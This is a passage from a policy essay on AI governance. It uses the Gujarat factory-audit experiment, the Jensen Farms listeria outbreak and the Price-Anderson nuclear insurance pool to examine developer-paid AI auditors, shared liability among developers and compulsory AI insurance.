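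Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory (most of the sample) cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Some factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200.

To measure the actual pollution, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to test for the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors hired by the factories had reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without being low enough to raise suspicion.

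Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, about a third of all the readings they passed. If the law had let factories use a passing reading as a complete defence, many of their neighbours would have lost claims because of a false report.

### The reform and its effects

For the factories in the reformed group, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

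- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed $900 from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

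The table compares the two arrangements near the end of the second year. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so it allows comparison across pollutants.

| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
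| Particle readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings actually just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both the old and new rules, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The reform therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

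Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them presumably stayed above the limit.

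The factories where honest audits reduced pollution were also the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

The experiment didn't change anyone's liability. Factories paid to reduce their pollution, and people nearby were exposed to less of it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but the estimate relies on strong assumptions and leaves out some of the factories' costs.

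### Four changes in one package

Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them (except that accuracy pay started a year late). The 473 factories were too few to test each change separately.

There is some weaker evidence about two of them, accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. That suggests the pay mattered, unless something else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old arrangement, perhaps because they realised engineers might recheck those factories too.

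The changes probably also depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and invented the readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business, despite the rechecks. And if auditors had been assigned at random but paid less than an honest audit costs, they would still have had to skip measurements.

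Suppose an honest but critical report has a 50% chance of losing an AI auditor a client worth $4 million in future profits. The auditor then loses $2 million on average by reporting honestly. If the government rechecks one report in five and always recognises a lenient one, being caught must cost the auditor at least $10 million to offset that loss. If a public body assigns the work regardless of what the auditor reports, the auditor loses no business by being honest, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

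### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random throughout the state, so neither the factory nor an official picks them. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Factories still pay for the audits, but the fee is fixed, so they can't offer more for a more favorable report.

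J-PAL's account of the statewide scheme gives no measurement of whether the scheme has worked as well as the experiment. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. According to a summary of their grant on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many additional factories to get a few to clean up. The audit reform seems to have worked better than sending more inspectors under the old system.

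India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. TaxTMI reports that the rules also assign registered auditors at random and let the government suspend or bar them. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fund so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

### A superior rating before a fatal outbreak

In 2011, Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, got a "superior" audit rating just before its melons killed people. It had hired the food-safety company Primus Labs, which subcontracted the audit to a smaller firm. On 25 July, an auditor spent about four hours at the packing plant and gave it 96 out of 100.

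Within days, people who had eaten the farm's cantaloupes began falling ill with listeria, a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous for older people and pregnant women. The outbreak sickened 147 people in 28 states and killed 33. Government inspectors later found the bacteria in the plant, along with pooled water and equipment that was hard to clean. The auditor had noted that the wash water contained no disinfectant, but still gave the plant its high score.

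Jensen Farms filed for bankruptcy in May 2012. The two brothers who owned it pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food and received probation and home detention. Victims and their families sued the farm, the distributor, retailers and the auditor, Primus. Primus argued that it owed no duty to people who ate the melons, but at least one federal judge let a claim against it proceed. The parties settled most of the cases on confidential terms, so the amount Primus paid isn't public.

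As in the breast implant case, victims sought compensation from the auditor once the producer couldn't pay. They argued that a careful audit would have led the company to fix the danger, and a bystander injured by an AI system might make a similar argument against its auditor.

It is harder to say whether the farm's payment caused the lenient rating. The auditor may have honestly followed a weak checklist, in which case a randomly assigned auditor using the same checklist would have given a similar score. We also can't tell from one outbreak how often paid food audits miss serious dangers. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of bias because it compared the same audit firms under two arrangements.

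### The American AI rules compared

Rules in Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act are meant to make AI auditors independent, but all of them let the developer choose and pay the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, which is still before the House of Representatives, has separate rules for its yearly audit and for licensed assessors (IVOs).

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
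|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | Company being audited | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | Developer | Company being audited | Developer | Not specified; presumably the developer |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | No | No for IVOs; general independence rules for other auditors | No | Not addressed; left to Commerce's conflict-of-interest rules |
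| Who checks the auditor | No designated body | Government Operations Agency | No designated body | Commerce Department |
| Who sees the report | Developer in full; state and public get a redacted copy | Company being audited; auditor keeps a copy | Developer in full; public gets a redacted copy | Developer and Commerce in full; public gets a redacted copy |

Illinois and California both allow the developer to pay its auditor an ordinary fee. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows the developer to pay its yearly auditor and does not bar it from paying an IVO.

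The ban on result-based fees solves only part of the problem, because an auditor that receives $2 million whatever it finds still has a reason to be lenient if the developer can hire someone else next year. The FRONTIER Act applies this ban to the yearly audit but not to IVOs, even though IVOs have the more important job. Commerce would have to add it by regulation. To get a licence, an IVO would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, although most of its income might come from the developers it assesses.

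California will require each IVO to report every year to the agency and the legislature on funding sources relevant to its independence, according to Mondaq. These reports could show that an IVO gets most of its income from one developer, but they wouldn't stop that developer from replacing an IVO it found too strict.

Commerce's power to order a fresh assessment from an IVO is the closest thing to Gujarat's rechecks. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of reassessments or require a different IVO to do them. A firm that checks its own work has little reason to report that its first assessment was wrong.

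Because Commerce gets an IVO's report at the same time as the developer, the developer can't press for changes to a finished report before Commerce sees it, though it could still do so while the IVO is writing. The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One clause gives Commerce access to a redacted report, while another requires developers to send Commerce unredacted copies of anything they publish with redactions.

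### The case against letting developers choose

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers select and pay IVOs is a design flaw because it would give IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own money at stake.

The evidence from Gujarat supports the essay's diagnosis, but it also shows that a government can make audits more honest without replacing auditors with insurers. Defenders of IVOs offer other answers, based on reputation, licensing and competition.

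An auditor with a good reputation has more to lose from a false report. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market. They also suggest that reputation works better with few auditors, as is likely with AI, but doubt that it is enough without regulation.

Reputation helps most if the people who choose the auditor care about accuracy. Miles Brundage, whose nonprofit promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses buying AI models may demand audits as assurance. These customers could reject a weak auditor's report. But they have more reason to worry about a model that fails in their own business than about one that helps a stranger make a weapon.

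Licensing, which Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes, gives the government a say too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defend licensed IVOs in Fortune (2026), pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But public companies do choose and pay their auditors, so the comparison doesn't answer the essay's objection.

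Gujarat also licensed auditors under its old system, but false reports were still widespread, probably because the regulator rarely learned which reports were false. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce more power to identify false reports, but licensing will make IVOs honest only if Commerce uses that power.

Competition is supposed to give private assessors a reason to develop better tests and keep them up to date. That may work if they compete on quality, but in Gujarat auditors competed largely on price and leniency. Fathom concedes part of this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, writing that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally than compulsory ones. It leaves open whether there should be a single independent verification organization.

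Fathom has also compared an IVO's work to an "independent crash test" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. But the US government's crash testers usually buy the cars themselves from dealers. An AI arrangement modelled on those tests would take the choice of tester away from the developer.

### Assigning AI auditors

There are already proposals to do this for AI. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, select and pay the assessors of general-purpose AI. California's expert report also suggested that state officials could assign auditors. Developers could still cover the cost by paying a fixed levy, as factories in Gujarat now pay a fixed fee.

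Random assignment would be harder with AI than with factories. Dozens of audit firms could measure smoke and waste water, but very few can test a frontier model. Those few may also specialise in different risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. For example, a public body could assign an AI auditor from a qualified group for three years and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest or a security problem.

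Individual tests would be the easiest part of an AI audit to recheck. A second team could rerun a random sample of them on a saved copy of the model the first auditor examined, since the version in use may have changed. The team could then see whether the auditor had run the tests and reported the results correctly.

Judging whether an auditor chose the right tests is harder than checking whether it reported the results accurately. In Gujarat, the law specified the pollutants, so the engineers knew what to measure. An auditor of an AI system may report every result accurately and still never test for the ability that later causes a disaster. If its pay depended only on matching a second team's results, it would have no extra reason to look for dangers that neither team had been told to test for.

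## Nuclear power and AI insurance: losses too large for one company

An honest audit can show how well a developer controls its risks, but the developer may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. When the maker of PIP breast implants went bankrupt, its victims had to pursue the certifier instead. An AI disaster could do far more damage. In nuclear power, the United States has addressed this problem since 1957 by requiring reactor owners to buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. One proposal for AI would make rival developers cover what a failed developer can't pay, and another would require every developer to buy liability insurance.

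### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets and no insurance has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. It can't lose more than $10 billion, so it has no more financial reason to be careful than if the harm were $10 billion. Victims or the state bear the other $40 billion. An audit that exposed carelessness might help the victims win in court, but they still couldn't collect more than $10 billion.

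The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), worked out what follows from this. A company that pays for every accident it causes, as far as it can, will choose the level of care that minimises:

Cost of care + probability of harm × (assets or harm, whichever is smaller)

The best level of care for society depends on the total harm. A safeguard that cuts the developer's risk from 2% to 1% prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $100 million. A developer that considered only its own costs wouldn't spend $300 million on it.

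Negligence law works somewhat better, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts would treat leaving out the safeguard as careless, installing it saves the developer $200 million a year (2% of $10 billion). That saving still wouldn't justify a $300 million safeguard, but it would justify one that cost $150 million.

An audit law could make the safeguard compulsory. But Shavell points out that safety regulation doesn't charge a company for the harm it may still cause, so the company may take on activities that aren't worth their risk. Suppose the model earns $600 million a year. The developer spends $300 million a year on the safeguard and expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it releases the model for an expected profit of $200 million. The expected harm is still $500 million, however, which brings the full cost to $800 million, so society as a whole would be better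 off without the model.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a reactor, and the NRC inspects the plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the reactor's owner bears all liability for nuclear damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that after a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences. A good inspection record would therefore protect the owner against a victim's claim much less than a good audit report might protect an AI developer.

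Steering liability to the owner protects its equipment suppliers, much as the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed AI auditors. But Price-Anderson also makes sure there is money to pay claims against the owner. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $50 billion of damage to the public.

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The private insurance that every nuclear site must carry |
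| Next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| Remaining $33.7 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident. The basic charge is up to about $158 million per reactor, with a possible 5% surcharge. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The total available is about $16.3 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for the first $500 million of coverage as about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

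No accident has yet required payments from the pool. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a suit over residents' economic losses. They paid about $71 million altogether, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

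The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. If three reactors at one American site released radiation, as three did at Fukushima, the Price-Anderson Act would cap liability at about $48 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

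### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt company wouldn't give them. The industry still considers the cap a condition for building new reactors.

Both sides have a point, because Price-Anderson can pay victims more than ordinary liability would while giving the owner less reason to prevent an accident. Suppose a company with $10 billion of assets owned the one reactor in the $50 billion accident. Under ordinary liability, victims could collect $10 billion from it. Under Price-Anderson they get $16.3 billion, but the company pays only $165.9 million, no more than any other owner. Cutting the annual chance of such an accident by one percentage point would reduce its expected payments by about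 $1.7 million a year, compared with $100 million under ordinary liability.

The liability cap removes most of the incentive that comes from having to compensate the public, so safety depends more on inspectors and on the other losses the owner faces. The owner could lose a valuable reactor and its licence. It would also have to clean up the site, and since Three Mile Island the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of insurance for that at each site.

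Defenders of pooling argue that reactor owners monitor one another because they share the cost of an accident. But one owner has little reason to do this alone, because cutting another plant's annual accident risk by one percentage point saves the owner only about $1.7 million a year for each reactor it owns. The same cut saves all the owners together about $158 million a year, which could pay for a lot of joint inspection.

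Nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and help run accreditation programmes for operators, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He partly credits insurers for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining. The fall doesn't show how much it helped that reactor owners share the cost of accidents, because government regulation also mattered, and owners have another reason to care about each other's safety, since one bad accident can turn the public against them all.

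### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes requiring frontier AI companies to cover whatever another developer can't pay after causing a catastrophe. He modelled the plan on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

In the $50 billion example, the developer would lose its whole $10 billion, and its rivals would pay the other $40 billion. A formula would divide that sum according to each rival's riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. A rival assigned 40% of the $40 billion would owe $16 billion.

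Unlike Price-Anderson, this arrangement doesn't reduce what the company that caused the disaster has to pay. The $300 million safeguard is still worth only $100 million to that developer, but it is now worth $400 million to its rivals, who could help pay for it or press the developer to install it. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, share tools for controlling models, and arrange outside audits of one another.

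Audits would probably be stricter if rivals, rather than the developer, chose the auditor, because the rivals would have to pay for any danger the auditor missed. An independent auditor could also examine a developer's secrets without passing them to competitors. But each rival would prefer to let the others do the monitoring. The rival with a 10% share gains only $40 million from the safeguard, so the group would need a way to make every member contribute.

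Friedman would exempt developers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety. They might also use the exemption to hold back a competitor or agree on weak standards. Because they would all pay if victims won, they would share an interest in keeping damaging evidence out of court. Victims would be better off if the law let a regulator see what the developers told one another and kept the audit reports available to plaintiffs.

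Another weakness is that Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but his suggested formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care. Two developers that used the same computing power and earned the same revenue would owe the same share, even if one had spent ten times as much on safeguards. Audit results could make the formula fairer, but a developer would then have billions of dollars at stake in getting a lenient report.

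Moral hazard is also a risk if rivals start paying too early. If they began paying after the first $5 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $50 million to the responsible developer, unless it expected to repay them. Friedman thinks the simplest answer is to make the developer use up everything it has first. But he worries this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, so he also considers starting the shared payments sooner and making the developer repay its rivals over time. However, many developers in trouble would claim to be close to such a discovery.

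The plan can't cover a large enough disaster either. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A flaw shared by several developers' models could make all of those developers liable at once. Even if only one developer were at fault, a catastrophe might scare investors away from the whole industry, so its rivals would be worth least when they had to pay. Friedman concedes that his plan does little if courts rarely find developers liable.

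### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors paid by developers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory insurance, modeled on nuclear power insurance. Developers have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. In the running example, four fifths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims or the state.

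Shavell showed in 1986 that whether compulsory insurance makes a company more careful depends on what its insurer can observe, and he analysed the question further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). The next table applies his argument to the developer with the 2% risk and the $300 million safeguard. It assumes that the developer pays for every accident it causes, as far as it can, and that the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss.

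| Yearly cost to the developer | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200m | $400m | Skip it |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $1bn | $800m | Install it |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can't check the safeguard | $1bn | $1.3bn | Skip it |

When the insurer can check whether a developer has installed the safeguard, it halves the premium for one that has. The developer still has to pay at least $800 million a year for the risk, so it won't release a model that earns only $600 million. When the insurer can't check, the premium still discourages that release, but a developer that does release a model has no financial reason to reduce a risk that its insurer bears. It might even drop a cheaper safeguard that it would have kept when it stood to lose its own $10 billion.

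So an insurer may need audits as much as a regulator does. It would want them to be accurate, because it pays for losses from risks the auditor misses. If the insurer hired the auditor, the auditor would also have less reason to please the developer.

However, insurers want to reduce the claims they pay, and they can sometimes do so without preventing harm. Trout reports that some cyber insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with policyholders, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the policyholders' liability but made it harder for them to learn from the attacks. To address this, Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and making developers liable for some catastrophes even without proof that they were at fault.

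Cyber insurance also suggests that insurers may not check their customers closely. In a 2025 study, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but made only shallow demands on security. Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as a second login step. He adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size would discourage it from taking on too much risk.

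Insurers also have few past AI losses on which to base a price. Trout thinks they can manage with little data because nuclear insurers did so in the 1970s. Those insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be much closer than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. Insurers can also test an AI model far more cheaply than a reactor. But a developer can alter a model within weeks of a test, much faster than reactors change.

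A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insurance. Shavell finds that this can work better when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because the company's own money remains at stake. But it would shut out smaller developers whose models are worth the risk, because a company that could afford a fair premium might still not own $50 billion.

### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

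Developers couldn't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe, even if the law required it. The fullest account of the market is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS. Fathom, which promotes licensed AI auditors, sponsored the research. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

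In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring $50 billion of cover would therefore amount to a ban, while one requiring only $500 million would still leave $39.5 billion of the victims' $40 billion shortfall in the example.

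Businesses that use AI were also losing existing cover. They had generally assumed that their ordinary liability policies covered harm from AI, but from January 2026 insurers could add standard clauses excluding generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. If the gas company in the California example had such a clause, it might have to pay the injured woman's $2 million itself.

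More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests they received, according to a report cited by CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

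Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions were still spreading in November 2026, to professional liability as well as general policies, and that most businesses hadn't checked their cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. An exclusion shifts the loss from the insurer to the business, and then to the victim if the business can't pay.

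The law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), thinks that a business attacked by an AI agent may be able to claim on its own cyber policy, while the policy of the agent's operator may not cover the attack. So the companies breached in Irregular's tests may have had some protection even if they couldn't win a lawsuit. But their insurers would then pay for a developer's mistake, unless they recovered the money from the developer.

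A few insurers began selling policies specifically for AI, with different checks before they would offer cover.

| Insurer | Reported cover | What the insurer checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Up to $50m | Certification against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Munich Re | Up to $50m for errors by AI models | An agreed measure of accuracy or error rate for the model |
| Beazley | Not reported | Answers to questions about how the customer manages AI |

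AIUC's policy comes closest to requiring an audit. AIUC wrote the standard that customers must pass and earns more if more of them pass, but it also pays claims if the standard is too weak. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often judge risk by running simulated tests of AI systems, which it calls a "de facto audit". These tests cover fairly ordinary errors by a customer's system, so they are poor evidence about whether a frontier model could help with a biological weapon.

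Some experts expect the shortage to ease. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and expected a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one had for cyberattacks. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

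### Losses that insurers can't spread

Even a mature market might not cover an AI catastrophe, because insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. A flaw in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer that covered them all would face all their claims together.

Developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout prefers this because a mutual could charge riskier developers more, inspect them and pay for shared safety research. If the developers refused, he would have the government require insurance and make insurers offer it through a common pool. A mutual brings in no outside money for the largest losses, so it has some of the same weaknesses as Friedman's plan, although it does collect premiums before an accident.

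Some large technology companies already insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives. A captive doesn't add an independent check, and it gives victims no one new to collect from unless it buys cover from outside insurers. A law requiring insurance would therefore achieve very little if it accepted a captive alone.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which governments could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happened, the fund would pay for losses and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The fund would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But the investors would need someone to assess the developer, and if they relied on a grade the developer had paid for, they would repeat the mistake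 investors in mortgage securities made before 2008.

CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. It cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report outlined about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government paying only for losses above both. In the $50 billion example, a $20 billion fund would leave taxpayers with $29.5 billion. Developers would have less reason to prevent that part of the loss unless the government charged them for the protection or checked their safeguards.

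The government would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. A nuclear accident usually happens at a known site under one regulator, but a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of companies in different industries. Lawyers could argue for years about whether those losses counted as one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of cover. The insurers argued that the attack fell under a policy exclusion for acts of war. They settled with Merck in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.
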